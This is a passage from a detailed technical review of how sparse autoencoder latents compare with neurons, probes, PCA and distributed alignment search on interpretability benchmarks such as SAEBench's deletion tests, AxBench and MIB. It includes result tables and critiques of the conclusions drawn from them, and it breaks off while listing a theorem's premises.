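|---|---|---|---|
| For accountants | 65 | 93 | 89 |
| For architects | 94 | 70 | 94 |
| For attorneys | 90 | 95 | 72 |

The targeted probes lose 30, 25 and 23 points, an average of 26. The six other entries are losses of 2, 6, 1, 1, 5 and 0 points, an average of 2.5. The TPP score is 26 − 2.5 = 23.5 points, or 0.235. Most of the side effects occur between accountants and attorneys, so some of the deleted latents may respond to office work in general.

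An autoencoder scores low if its latents for a class are incomplete, because the targeted probe then loses little accuracy. It also scores low if those latents represent other classes too, because the other probes then lose too much accuracy.

### Why delete instead of swap

Karvonen and colleagues chose deletion because a swap in RAVEL can succeed even when the researcher has found only part of the concept. Suppose five latents represent France with strengths 4, 1, 1, 1 and 1, and one latent represents Japan with strength 5. If the researcher turns off the strongest France latent and turns on the Japan latent, France has a total strength of 4 and Japan has 5, so the model may well answer "Japan". If the researcher only turns off the strongest France latent, a probe will probably still detect France from the remaining four. The researcher has to find all five latents to remove the concept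 completely.

This makes deletion the stricter test of whether a small group of latents contains a concept. Deleting only part of the concept can still raise the score, because a probe can change its prediction before all the information about the concept is gone, and SCR gives partial credit. Both tests also keep the reconstruction error, so the probe can still use any information about gender that the autoencoder failed to copy, however many latents the researchers delete.

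Matryoshka autoencoders lead on SCR and TPP at an L0 between 40 and 200, and ReLU autoencoders come last. The lead is large on SCR, as it was in the autoencoders that Ghosh and colleagues retrained. Karvonen and colleagues found the same ranking of designs when they deleted anywhere from 5 to 50 latents, but a different one when they deleted 500.

Matryoshka has no such lead on SCR in Pythia-160M. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that a small model represents professions and demographics too weakly for the test to work. The two deletion tests also give their best scores at different levels of sparsity. TPP scores are much higher at an L0 above 400, while SCR scores usually peak at an L0 between 20 and 200. Nobody has a good explanation for the difference.

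In a control experiment, Karvonen and colleagues found that autoencoders trained on a copy of Pythia-1B with random weights scored higher on TPP than autoencoders trained on the real model. They warn that TPP isn't meant for comparing different language models, because probes on the random model start from a lower accuracy. Still, a probe on the random model's residual stream was 84% accurate, compared with 94% for the trained model, so much of what these probes detect must be available from the words of the text alone. Chanin has since found both SCR and TPP unreliable.

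### Autoencoders against ordinary probes

A single dimension of the residual stream is a weak baseline, because someone who wanted to detect a concept would train a probe on the whole hidden vector. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested whether latents offer any advantage over such a probe.

The study collected 113 yes-or-no datasets and used hidden vectors from Gemma-2-9B, repeating the main experiments on Llama-3.1-8B. Its autoencoder probes use the 16 or 128 latents that differ most between the two classes. The baselines are five standard methods, from logistic regression to small neural networks, applied to the hidden vector. The study scores each classifier by AUC, the probability that it gives a random positive example a higher score than a random negative one. Random guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect classifier gets 1.

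Trying many autoencoders and reporting the best test score gives autoencoders an unfair advantage. Kantamneni and colleagues avoid this by choosing the best method for each dataset on validation data and then measuring that method on test data. They do this once with autoencoder probes among the options and once without. With plenty of balanced data, they selected an autoencoder probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and including these probes slightly lowered average performance.

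Kantamneni and colleagues found no meaningful improvement on average from autoencoder probes when they cut the training set to as few as two examples, made one class as rare as 5%, or flipped up to half of the labels. They tested these conditions because latents might be more useful when data are poor, since a probe that starts from meaningful units has less to learn.

They also did worse when the test texts differed from the training texts. One latent detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUC of 0.99, but its AUC fell to 0.64 when the sentences were translated into French. It did not fire on the French phrase. Someone who had seen only English examples would have labeled the latent "living room", though it responds to the English words rather than to the concept.

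Researchers at Anthropic had earlier reported a slight advantage for autoencoder probes on one dataset, which Kantamneni and colleagues partly reproduced. When both kinds of probe used only the last token, autoencoder probes did better on 2.2% of datasets. This rose to 19.6% when the autoencoder probes could use each latent's highest activation anywhere in the text, then fell to 8.7% when the ordinary probes could also use the whole text. These percentages are consistent with 1, 9 and 4 datasets out of 46, so the exact figures mean little, but much of the apparent advantage clearly came from giving only the autoencoder probes access to the whole text.

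Newer autoencoder designs didn't help significantly either. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight designs, using autoencoders from SAEBench, and found a slight improvement in newer designs that was much smaller than the spread of the data. This agrees with SAEBench's own result for sparse probing.

The latents did succeed in one case, on a standard dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. A single latent classified many of the sentences differently from their labels, and those labels often turned out to be wrong. An ordinary probe also exposed these errors, but the latent was considerably more accurate on the mislabeled sentences.

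These results are stronger evidence against using autoencoders as detectors than against the claim that their latents match concepts. Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge that even the model's true features might give a probe only a mild advantage, because an ordinary probe can already combine all the dimensions of the vector.

### Detecting and steering in AxBench

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested the same methods on both detecting and producing a concept in *AxBench*. They took 500 concepts for each of four layers, two in Gemma-2-2B and two in Gemma-2-9B, from the published labels of Gemma Scope's latents. A language model wrote texts containing each concept, and each concept has 144 training examples, including texts without it. The test set also contains texts that use a related word in a different sense.

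In the second task, steering, the researchers shift the model's hidden vectors along a direction while it answers an unrelated instruction. This should make the answer include the concept. A language model gives the answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for how well it includes the concept, follows the instruction and reads as fluent text. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three, so an answer rated 0 on any of them scores 0 overall.

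The simplest direction is the difference in means:

w = (mean hidden vector with the concept) − (mean hidden vector without it)

To detect the concept, a researcher multiplies a hidden vector by w, and to steer, adds a multiple of w to it. Wu and colleagues use a linear probe's direction in the same way. Their own method, ReFT-r1, learns one direction for both tasks together. The averages over the four layers were as follows:

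| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Latent chosen on labeled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Latent chosen by its published label | 0.695 | 0.165 |

Asking the model to mention the concept works best for steering, and autoencoders do worse than the difference in means at both steering and detection. The latents do poorly even though the concepts were drawn from their own labels. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the labels are part of the problem. Choosing the latent by its performance on labeled examples, rather than by its published label, raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917, so the label often pointed to a latent that was far from the best detector available. Even 0.917 is barely better than the 0.914 scored by a classifier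 that only counts words.

Better detection didn't lead to better steering. The latents chosen on labeled examples detected concepts much better than the other latents but were slightly worse for steering. The linear probe detected concepts about as well as any method but was worse for steering than either kind of latent.

### Why a good detector can be a poor handle

A detector only has to respond to the concept, and it may use information about something else to do so. Suppose a hidden vector has two neurons. The first holds the sum of how French and how formal a text is, and the second holds only how formal it is. Subtracting the second from the first leaves exactly how French the text is, so a probe will learn the direction (1, −1).

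A text with no French and a formality of 3 has the vector (3, 3). To raise French to 4 along the probe's direction, we add (2, −2) and get (5, 1), but this also lowers formality from 3 to 1. The right edit is to add (4, 0), which gives (7, 3) and leaves formality unchanged. If French texts are as formal as others on average, the difference in means points in the same direction as (4, 0). That would explain why the difference in means steered better than the probe in AxBench although both were equally good at detection, but Wu and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

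An autoencoder uses one direction, the encoder's, to detect a concept and another, the decoder's, to change the hidden vector. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, therefore expect the decoder's direction to be the cleaner representation of a concept. But even a clean direction is a poor way to control the model if later layers make little use of it.

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, distinguish input features, which respond to particular words, from output features, which make the model produce particular words. One input feature, a latent at layer 8, fires reliably on the word "primary". Amplifying it moderately has no clear effect on the topic, and amplifying it strongly makes the model repeat "school", as though the previous word had been "primary". One output feature, a latent at layer 22, promotes the word "hair". The words that activate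 it don't overlap with the words it promotes, but amplifying it produces fluent sentences about hair.

To find output features, Arad and colleagues list the 20 words that a latent's decoder direction most directly promotes. They amplify the latent while the model continues the neutral phrase "In my experience," and take the best-ranked word on the list. If r is that word's rank, p its probability and V the number of words in the vocabulary, then

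P = (1 − r/V) × p

output score = P with the latent amplified − P without

Latents tended to be input features in the first half of the model's layers and output features in the last third. Few scored highly as both. Sparse probing therefore can't identify the latents that are best for steering, and a latent that does badly on sparse probing may still be useful for steering.

Selecting the right latents is harder when a concept is split over several of them. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that the latents with the highest statistical association with a behavior aren't the best set for steering. Other latents with directions similar to a probe's can steer about as well, so a selection that leaves them out misses useful parts of the concept.

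### Whether better selection rescues autoencoders

Arad and colleagues repeated AxBench's steering test on Gemma-2-9B and discarded latents with low output scores:

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Latents, as Wu and colleagues reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Latents, repeated without a filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Latents with an output score of at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| Latents with an output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
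| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |

The filter brings the autoencoders' scores close to LoRA's, but it explains only part of the gain. At layer 31, about three quarters of the improvement over AxBench's figure appeared without any filter, so that part must come from other differences in the experiment. The filter also drops every concept whose latent fails it, while the scores for LoRA and prompting cover the full list of concepts.

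*From Input to Output* (2026) accounts for this loss by measuring the steering score at every share of concepts kept. On 500 concepts in Gemma-2-2B, a filter based on both what activates a latent and what the latent changes did 30.5% better than filtering by the output score and 23.2% better than no filter. If both percentages refer to the same measure, filtering by the output score did about 6% worse than no filter, so its benefit may depend on the model and layer.

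Jørgensen and Hansen changed the labels instead. They matched latents in Gemma-2-9B to the tags that users give their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and kept the 50 best matches per site. On several sites, steering with these latents worked about as well as AxBench's LoRA baseline, though worse than prompting. The tags are simpler than AxBench's concepts, and prompting improved with them too, so part of the gain comes from the easier concepts. But on the rating for including the concept, latents scored nearly as high as prompting, which they hadn't done with the published labels.

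Jørgensen and Hansen found that removing the output score from their selection made only a modest difference. Latents they had chosen for detection alone often controlled the concept too, which surprised them and fits poorly with a sharp division between input and output features. A possible reason is that a tag such as "baseball" describes a whole post, and a latent that follows the topic through a long text is more likely to affect the next words than one that recognizes a single word.

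None of these studies includes DAS, and MIB's baselines don't include a probe. The 2024 RAVEL experiments used the older Llama2-7B, so no single table ranks probes, autoencoders and DAS on current models. AxBench can't substitute for one, because steering toward a topic doesn't test whether a model's other knowledge stays intact.

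## Comparing autoencoders, neurons and distributed alignment search in MIB

MIB's causal variable track tests five methods in the same way. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns its directions from swaps. Three methods train a mask in the same way but over different features: neurons, principal components (PCA) and autoencoder latents. The fifth swaps the whole hidden vector, which shows how much a method can score without selecting anything. Mueller and colleagues conclude from the results that DAS works best and that latents are no better than neurons.

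MIB runs each method at many layers and reports the mean accuracy over those layers, followed by the accuracy at the best layer in brackets. A method that scores 50 at three layers and 90 at a fourth would get 60 (90).

The best layer's score better indicates whether a method can separate the variable anywhere in the model, but it slightly overstates every method's performance because it is the highest of many noisy scores. The mean across layers is more useful to someone who doesn't know which layer to look in, though it includes layers where the variable may not be present. The 2024 RAVEL experiments reported only the best layer, so their scores correspond to the numbers in brackets.

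### Continent, country and language

For the continent of a city in Gemma-2 2B, the table also gives each score as points above 50, the score of a method that changes nothing:

| Method | Accuracy | Mean, points above 50 | Best layer, points above 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 75 (85) | 25 | 35 |
| Masked neurons | 66 (71) | 16 | 21 |
| Masked latents | 64 (72) | 14 | 22 |
| Masked PCA | 63 (70) | 13 | 20 |
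| Whole vector | 48 (62) | −2 | 12 |

DAS scores 75 and neurons score 66, which puts DAS more than one and a half times as far above the floor. With DAS, the swap changes the continent 50 percentage points more often than it disturbs another attribute. The difference is 32 points for neurons and 28 for latents. DAS covers only half of the distance from the floor to a perfect score on average, and 70% at its best layer.

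Neurons, latents and principal components score within three points of one another. The results are similar for the other city attributes and for Llama-3.1 8B. Across the RAVEL results, latents trail neurons by one to four points.

A gap of one point is too small to interpret. In *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow*, five training runs of the same autoencoder configuration had RAVEL scores with a standard deviation of 0.9 points. Those scores are from SAEBench's version of the test, but they give an idea of how much retraining alone can change a score.

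The methods rank in the same order as in the 2024 experiments on Llama2-7B, but the gaps between their scores have changed. PCA scored about as badly as swapping the whole vector in 2024, but scores 15 points better than that in MIB. The 2024 experiments used a classifier to select which components and latents to swap, whereas MIB uses a mask trained on swaps. The comparison is rough because the language model and the attributes also differ, but it suggests that PCA did badly in 2024 largely because the wrong components were selected.

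Swapping the whole vector scores 62 at the best layer, which is surprising because a swap that changes everything should score 50. Matching answers alone would explain the 62 only if both cities had the same answer to about a quarter of the questions about the other attributes, which seems high for random pairs.

Timing is another possible explanation. Suppose that by some layer the model has already copied the city's language to a later token but not yet its continent. Swapping the city's entire vector at that layer would change the continent and leave the language alone, even though the researcher had not separated the two attributes. Part of every method's score at its best layer may come from this timing effect.

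### The letter of the answer

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues tested two variables on the MCQA and ARC questions, the answer token (the letter) and the answer position. The results for the answer token were as follows:

| Method | MCQA, Gemma-2 | MCQA, Llama-3.1 | MCQA, Qwen-2.5 | ARC, Gemma-2 | ARC, Llama-3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 95 (97) | 94 (100) | 86 (95) | 88 (94) | 88 (99) |
| Masked neurons | 84 (99) | 86 (100) | 46 (94) | 82 (99) | 85 (100) |
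| Masked PCA | 57 (96) | 65 (99) | 22 (76) | 78 (98) | 84 (100) |
| Masked latents | 73 (90) | 80 (99) | – | 70 (89) | 74 (94) |
| Whole vector | 61 (100) | 77 (100) | 35 (99) | 63 (100) | 68 (100) |

At its best layer, swapping the whole vector scores 99 or 100 everywhere, although it doesn't separate the variable from anything else in the vector. It scores this high because the variable is the model's entire output. Copying the variable should make the model print the counterfactual prompt's letter, and the model also prints that letter if everything at the end of the prompt comes from the counterfactual run. In the last layers, the vector at the final token has little left to do except determine the next word, so replacing it changes the answer, and the test doesn't require anything else to stay the same.

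RAVEL includes pairs with questions about other attributes, so a method that copies too much scores lower. The tests for the answer token include no such pairs, so a score of 100 at the best layer shows that the chosen vector controls the answer, but not that the method has isolated a variable.

The means across layers are more informative. For Gemma-2 on MCQA, DAS averages 95 and its best layer scores 97, so it must work at nearly every layer, including early ones where the model is unlikely to have worked out the answer yet. This is possible because a method may use a different token at each layer. In the early layers, DAS can probably change the letter where it appears in the list, so that the model later finds the new letter there. Swapping the whole vector averages only 61, presumably because at many layers the vector also contains information that doesn't fit the base prompt.

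### The position of the answer

For the answer position, copying the final answer is usually wrong, because the model should print a letter from its own prompt. The scores are lower, and the methods are easier to tell apart:

| Method | MCQA, Gemma-2 | MCQA, Llama-3.1 | MCQA, Qwen-2.5 | ARC, Gemma-2 | ARC, Llama-3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 77 (93) | 77 (91) | 78 (100) | 76 (88) | 74 (84) |
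| Masked neurons | 63 (84) | 66 (73) | 60 (99) | 63 (80) | 69 (82) |
| Masked PCA | 52 (81) | 53 (74) | 54 (100) | 64 (81) | 72 (83) |
| Masked latents | 51 (65) | 58 (65) | – | 54 (70) | 55 (67) |
| Whole vector | 44 (77) | 46 (68) | 49 (99) | 43 (74) | 47 (72) |

The whole vector still scores well at its best layer, with 99 for Qwen-2.5 and between 68 and 77 for the others. This makes sense if the model first computes the position of the correct choice, say second, and only later retrieves the letter printed there. Between those steps, the vector at the end of the prompt contains the position but not the letter. Swapping in the whole vector from another prompt then makes the model retrieve the second letter in its own prompt, which is the correct result. In a later layer, the swapped-in vector already contains the other prompt's letter, so the swap fails.

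In Qwen-2.5, choosing the right layer is enough to separate position from letter almost perfectly. A featurizer can add almost no improvement at that layer, so ranking the methods there is uninformative. Featurizers can help more in the other two models, where DAS improves on the whole vector's best score by 12 to 23 points.

DAS also has the highest mean in every column of both tables. It beats neurons by 5 to 18 points for the position. For the answer token, the gap ranges from 3 points on ARC in Llama-3.1 to 40 in Qwen-2.5, where masked neurons score 94 at one layer but average 46 across layers. A guessed layer is therefore much more likely to give a good score with DAS.

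### The carried one and the repeated name

The addition results are little help in ranking the methods, because none of them does well. On Gemma-2, they score around chance when used to change the carry variable. On Llama-3.1, DAS scores 54 (65), which is weak for a variable with only two values.

How weak the result is depends on the pairs. If they are random, a mean of 54 is barely better than doing nothing. If every pair differed in the carry, doing nothing would score 0, so 54 would be a much larger improvement. Either way, the result doesn't show that latents or neurons are bad features, since even directions trained for the purpose mostly fail. Llama-3.1 may not represent a separate carry, or it may not keep it in any single vector the researchers tried.

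For indirect object identification, MIB reports the squared error of the predicted preference between the two names, so lower is better.

These errors are hard to read without a reference point. Suppose the position of the subject contributes 1 to the preference for "Mary" and its identity contributes 2, so the preference is 3. The counterfactual input reverses both clues. The errors of two trivial methods are then:

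| Target variable | Predicted preference | Error if nothing changes | Error if both clues change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | −1 + 2 = 1 | (3 − 1)² = 4 | (−3 − 1)² = 16 |
| Identity | 1 − 2 = −1 | (3 + 1)² = 16 | (−3 + 1)² = 4 |

Doing nothing gives an error of 4 for the position, and swapping everything gives an error of 4 for the identity. An error of 3 would be poor in both cases, and the reference values change in a model that weights the two clues differently. These errors can therefore be used to rank methods on one variable in one model, but comparing them across variables or averaging them with the accuracies from other tasks makes no sense.

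### How well the table supports the conclusions

DAS performs best on nearly all of the means, but less consistently at the best layer. For the answer token, masked neurons beat DAS in three of the five columns, tie in one and trail by a point in one. This is only weak evidence against DAS as a way of isolating a variable, because copying the whole vector does at least as well as either method. DAS can fall slightly short when copying the whole vector is the best solution, probably because it swaps a fixed number of directions. For continent and the answer position, where copying the whole vector is a mistake, DAS also leads at the best layer, except in Qwen-2.5, where PCA ties with it.

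Mueller and colleagues also conclude more generally that directions which don't line up with single neurons work better than those that do. Their results support this for DAS, but principal components and latents, which don't line up with neurons either, mostly do worse than neurons. In the two multiple-choice tables, neurons have a higher mean than PCA in eight of ten columns and a higher mean than latents in all eight columns that include latents. DAS's advantage comes from learning directions for the variable in question.

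The claim that latents are no better than neurons is well supported. On the multiple-choice tasks, the latents' mean scores are 6 to 14 points lower than the neurons', a much larger gap than on RAVEL. Mueller and colleagues allow one exception, the continent variable in Gemma-2. They base it on the best layer, where latents score 72 and neurons 71. But the latents' mean is two points lower, so it would be more accurate to call this result a tie.

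"MIB: A Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark" describes autoencoders as high-variance, meaning that their latents sometimes perform close to the best method and sometimes close to the worst. For example, on the multiple-choice task MCQA, latents in Llama-3.1 score 99 for the answer token, one point below the maximum. On the same questions in the same model, they score 65 for the answer position, the lowest best-layer score of the five methods.

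Whether latents do better than PCA depends on the task. For the continent in Gemma-2, the latents' mean is one point higher. Their mean is also higher in three of the four MCQA comparisons, including by 16 points for the answer token in Gemma-2 and 15 in Llama-3.1. On ARC, PCA leads by 8 to 17 points.

A shortage of training examples may explain why PCA does worse on MCQA than on ARC, relative to swapping the whole vector. PCA cannot produce more useful directions than the number of hidden vectors it learns from, and MCQA has only 110 training examples, against 2,251 for ARC. If Mueller and colleagues computed the components from those examples, the components for MCQA would have missed most of the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2's hidden vectors. The scores fit this explanation. With a complete set of components, a mask could always match the whole-vector swap by selecting every component. Yet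 for the answer token on MCQA, PCA's mean is lower than the whole vector's in all three models, while on ARC PCA's mean is well above the whole vector's.

### DAS learns from the answers

DAS unsurprisingly does better than an autoencoder, because it trains on swaps like those in the test and looks for a single variable, such as continent. The autoencoder learns a general dictionary before the variable is chosen, and the same dictionary is used for every variable.

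DAS also has many more values to adjust than a mask over neurons. For the continent in Gemma-2, it learns 288 directions of 2,304 numbers each, or about 660,000 numbers, while the mask has 2,304 switches. DAS evidently didn't just memorize its training pairs, because it kept its lead on new MCQA questions after training on 110 examples. But the extra flexibility makes it unfair to compare an autoencoder directly with DAS, so the DAS score is better read as a skyline, a practical estimate of how much separation the language model allows.

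This objection does not apply to the comparison with neurons, because masks over neurons and masks over latents are trained on the same pairs and expected answers. The neurons' one disadvantage is that nobody trained them to match concepts. An autoencoder is meant to replace the model's own coordinates with better ones, but on these tasks its latents did no better than the neurons.

Lack of supervision also can't be the whole reason for the latents' low scores. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) tested another unsupervised featurizer, a mixture of factor analyzers, on MIB. It divides the space of hidden vectors into regions and describes each region by its center and the main directions in which vectors vary around it. The experiment trained a mask over these features in the same way as for latents. On RAVEL, the new features beat PCA and latents by 3 to 16 points and beat masked neurons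 in five of six cases. On MCQA, they beat latents by up to 15 points and came close to neurons in Gemma.

Regions may suit a variable such as country better than directions do, because country takes many separate values and cities in Japan, for example, could well form their own cluster. But the new featurizer was trained on MIB's own training examples, while the autoencoders were trained on general text, so some of its advantage may come from training on the same kind of prompt. The scores also come from the validation split, which has only 50 examples for MCQA, so a 15-point lead there is a difference of seven or eight questions.

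### Other autoencoders might do better

Mueller and colleagues took the benchmark's autoencoders from two public collections, Gemma Scope for Gemma-2 and Llama Scope for Llama-3.1, instead of training their own. This is why the tables have no entry for latents in Qwen-2.5. Neither collection used the Matryoshka design, which did best on several of SAEBench's measures. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) calls the design a strong candidate for work with large dictionaries but says it doesn't fully fix the known faults of autoencoders.

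No run of Matryoshka autoencoders on MIB's causal variable track seems to have been published, so the objection stands for now. SAEBench's results suggest how much improvement to expect from one. When Ghosh and colleagues retrained the designs, Matryoshka's largest lead on RAVEL over JumpReLU, the design Gemma Scope uses, was 2.5 points, and with a smaller dictionary it fell slightly behind. An improvement of that size could bring latents level with neurons on the continent variable, where they trail by two points, but they would still be far behind DAS, which leads them by eleven. There is no comparable evidence for multiple choice, where latents are further behind.

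There is also reason to doubt that better training of any kind would raise the scores much. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes an experiment that froze core parts of an autoencoder at their random initial values and trained only the rest. On SAEBench's RAVEL test, these autoencoders scored about as well as fully trained ones, for both the BatchTopK and JumpReLU designs.

If partly random features do as well as learned ones, most of the performance probably comes from the trained mask. That makes it less likely that a better dictionary would have won in MIB. It also weakens the case against autoencoders, because a test that can't distinguish a trained dictionary from a partly random one is a poor way to find out whether the dictionary learned any concepts. The test can still show that latents have no practical advantage over neurons for someone who wants to change one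 attribute and is willing to train a mask.

### The mask has more to choose from

Gemma Scope's smaller dictionaries have about 16,000 latents, seven times the number of neurons in one of Gemma-2's hidden vectors. The mask needs a switch for each latent, learned from the same number of training examples as for neurons. Most latents are inactive on any given prompt, so the examples provide little or no information about whether many of the switches should be on.

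If scarce data were the main problem, latents should trail neurons most on the tasks with the fewest examples. The means allow a rough check:

| Task | Training examples | How far latents trail neurons |
|---|---|---|
| MCQA | 110 | 6 to 12 points |
| ARC | 2,251 | 9 to 14 points |
| RAVEL | 100,000 | 1 to 4 points |

The gap is smallest on RAVEL, which has by far the most data, and this fits the objection. But the gap is no smaller on ARC than on MCQA, although ARC has twenty times as many examples and uses the same two variables. In Llama-3.1, the gap is larger on ARC for both variables. The tasks also differ in other ways, so RAVEL's small gap could also mean that the autoencoders' dictionaries suit facts about cities better than the position of a choice in a list. This is plausible because web text mentions cities far more often than it includes multiple-choice tests.

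Masks over latents do pick up a lot of material that contributes little. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) used SAEBench's masks to collect latents that control the attributes of entities. Starting from 5,000 records, the masks selected the following numbers of latents:

| Design | Selected | Active in at least eight contexts |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 12,900 | 7,715 |
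| TopK | 2,828 | 1,167 |
| Matryoshka | 3,654 | 1,750 |

Between 40% and 59% of the selected latents were active in fewer than eight contexts. A latent that rarely fires rarely affects the loss, so training does little to switch it off. The Matryoshka autoencoder's mask was also larger than TopK's, so nesting the dictionary didn't produce the most compact selection.

A fairer test would give the mask fewer choices. Researchers could first discard latents that never fire on the training prompts, since these can't help train the mask. They could also train the masks for neurons and latents on growing amounts of RAVEL data. If the latents' scores were still rising at 100,000 examples while the neurons' had leveled off, the objection would be right.

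### The error keeps part of the old answer

MIB keeps the base input's reconstruction error, so no mask over latents can transfer what the autoencoder failed to reconstruct. Masks over neurons don't have this problem, because neurons make up the whole vector.

The multiple-choice results suggest that the autoencoder's reconstruction error matters. At its best layer, the whole-vector swap scores higher than masked latents in all eight comparisons, and for the answer token in Gemma-2 the difference is 10 points on MCQA and 11 on ARC. If an autoencoder copied hidden vectors perfectly, turning on every switch in the mask would reproduce the whole-vector swap, so masked latents could always match its score. Masked neurons match or beat the whole vector in most of these cases, so training a mask is not generally the obstacle. Latents may score lower at the best layer because part of the information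 about the answer is in the reconstruction error, which a mask over latents cannot swap.

However, SAEBench found that dropping the error instead of keeping it often improved RAVEL scores by only about two points. A gain of that size could close the gap to neurons on continent, but it is much too small to explain a deficit of 6 to 14 points on multiple choice, unless the errors there contain far more of the relevant information.

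Researchers could measure how much of the deficit comes from reconstruction error with one more run, which requires no training. They would switch on every latent at every layer and compare the score with that of the whole-vector swap. Any difference would be due to the reconstruction error alone. If the scores were the same, the deficit would come from the latents or from the mask that selects them.

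## Entering a new method, and when a high score is too easy to get

Anyone can enter a method in MIB's causal variable track. For each variable they want to test in a model, Mueller and colleagues ask for four things:

- a trained featurizer
- its trained inverse
- a list of the features that supposedly hold the variable
- a function that picks the token to intervene on in each prompt

If MIB doesn't already support an entrant's type of featurizer, the entrant also uploads Python code that saves and loads it. The project then runs the swaps on its private test set.

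The rules require the featurizer to be invertible, but they don't limit how complicated it can be. A high score might therefore reflect something the featurizer learned in training rather than something the language model represents.

### What the leaderboard averages

The leaderboard aggregates results over layers, token positions and types of input pair. The average over pair types takes some care to interpret, because a trivial method can do well on one type and fail on another.

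On the multiple-choice tasks, the counterfactual input changes the position of the correct choice, the letters, or both, and Mueller and colleagues average over these three types. Suppose the variable under test is the answer position, and the three types count equally:

| What the swap does | Only position differs | Only letters differ | Both differ | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 100 | 0 | 33 |
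| Copies the other prompt's answer | 100 | 0 | 0 | 33 |
| Copies the position alone | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The floor for the answer position is therefore about 33, compared with 50 for city attributes. For the answer letter, a swap that does nothing scores 0 and one that copies the whole answer scores 100. A score of 60 means something different in each case, so an average across tasks is hard to interpret.

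In the addition task, half the pairs are random. The other half change the carry and keep as much else as possible the same, as in 17 + 75 and 11 + 71. Setting the carry in 17 + 75 to 0 should give 82. But 82 is also the correct answer to 11 + 71, so a method that copies that whole answer, or just its first digit, passes without finding the carry.

Mueller and colleagues saw this in Llama-3.1. DAS seemed to find the carry at the last token in the middle layers on pairs of the second type, but it failed completely on random pairs. They conclude that the features probably held the tens digit of the answer, which is perfectly correlated with the carry in the pairs where DAS succeeded.

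On addition, a method that does nothing would average about 25 over the two types of pairs. One that copies the whole answer would score near 0 on the random pairs and near 100 on the others, or about 50 overall. DAS's published mean of 54 in Llama-3.1 is barely above that. Anyone who enters a method for addition should report the two types separately.

### One team and two methods

In 2025, the BlackboxNLP workshop on interpreting neural networks ran a shared task on MIB. The organizers, Arad and colleagues, received entries from three teams for the circuit track but only one for the causal variable track. That team, Lea Hirlimann and colleagues, submitted two extensions of DAS.

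The first new method, which Arad and colleagues call the nonlinear featurizer, adds a small neural network (a multilayer perceptron) at the stage where the features are mixed:

h = GeLU(W_u x)

x̂ = tanh(W_d h)

Here x is the list of features, W_u expands it into a longer list, and W_d shortens it again. GeLU is a smooth approximation of ReLU, and tanh maps every number to between −1 and 1. Training adjusts W_u and W_d. The method uses this network only during training.

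The second method, the orthogonal nonlinear projection, leaves out the multilayer perceptron and passes the features through tanh alone. The scores below are means over layers, with the best layer in brackets:

| Variable and model | DAS | Tanh alone | Perceptron and tanh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continent, Llama-3.1 | 75 (83) | 84 (89) | 83 (89) |
| Country, Llama-3.1 | 58 (64) | 70 (79) | 70 (78) |
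| Language, Llama-3.1 | 63 (70) | 72 (79) | 72 (79) |
| MCQA letter, Llama-3.1 | 94 (100) | – | 95 (100) |
| MCQA position, Llama-3.1 | 77 (91) | – | 81 (94) |
| MCQA letter, Qwen-2.5 | 86 (95) | 90 (98) | 89 (98) |
| MCQA position, Qwen-2.5 | 78 (100) | 78 (100) | 81 (100) |
| Carry, Llama-3.1 | 54 (65) | 53 (65) | – |

The team didn't submit results for Gemma-2, ARC or indirect object identification. Arad and colleagues describe the gains as significant across tasks and models, which is true for cities but overstates the other results. For a city's country, DAS scores 8 points above the floor of 50, and both new methods score 20 points above it. The gains on MCQA are 0 to 4 points, and there is no gain on addition.

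### Where the gains may come from

Given how the methods work, I don't think the results support the conclusion that Llama-3.1 stores facts about cities in a nonlinear way that DAS can't reach.

The first method drops its perceptron before scoring, so MIB presumably scores a rotation, like DAS, that the team trained differently. The same applies to the second method if it drops the tanh before scoring. If it keeps the tanh and undoes it exactly, the tanh makes no difference to a swap. Suppose a feature is 0.5 on the base input and 1.0 on the counterfactual input. Tanh turns these into 0.46 and 0.76. Replacing 0.46 with 0.76 and undoing the tanh gives 1.0, the same as swapping the original values.

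The improvement may come from better training or from a different number of directions. Arad and colleagues credit low-dimensional as well as nonlinear projections, whereas on the cities task MIB's DAS swaps an eighth of the residual stream's dimensions. Mueller and colleagues trained that DAS in a single pass over about 30,000 examples and acknowledge that they didn't search exhaustively for good settings. Retraining plain DAS with Arad and colleagues' settings would show how much the nonlinear parts contribute.

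Arad and colleagues have a different worry, that a very expressive featurizer might learn the causal variable itself instead of finding it in the language model. They call for more controls to rule this out. The addition result is mildly reassuring. If the tanh method could learn any variable by itself, it should have learned the carry, but it did no better than DAS. The perceptron method, which is the more expressive of the two in training, has no addition score.

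### How a flexible featurizer can fit any algorithm

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that this worry is justified in principle. Their theorem concerns featurizers that can be any invertible function, and it rests on five premises:

1. The possible inputs can be listed one by one. This holds for text, since every prompt is a finite string.
2. Two different inputs never produce the same hidden state at any layer, so the network never loses information about its input.
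3. At every layer, and for every possible answer, some hidden state makes the remaining layers give that answer.
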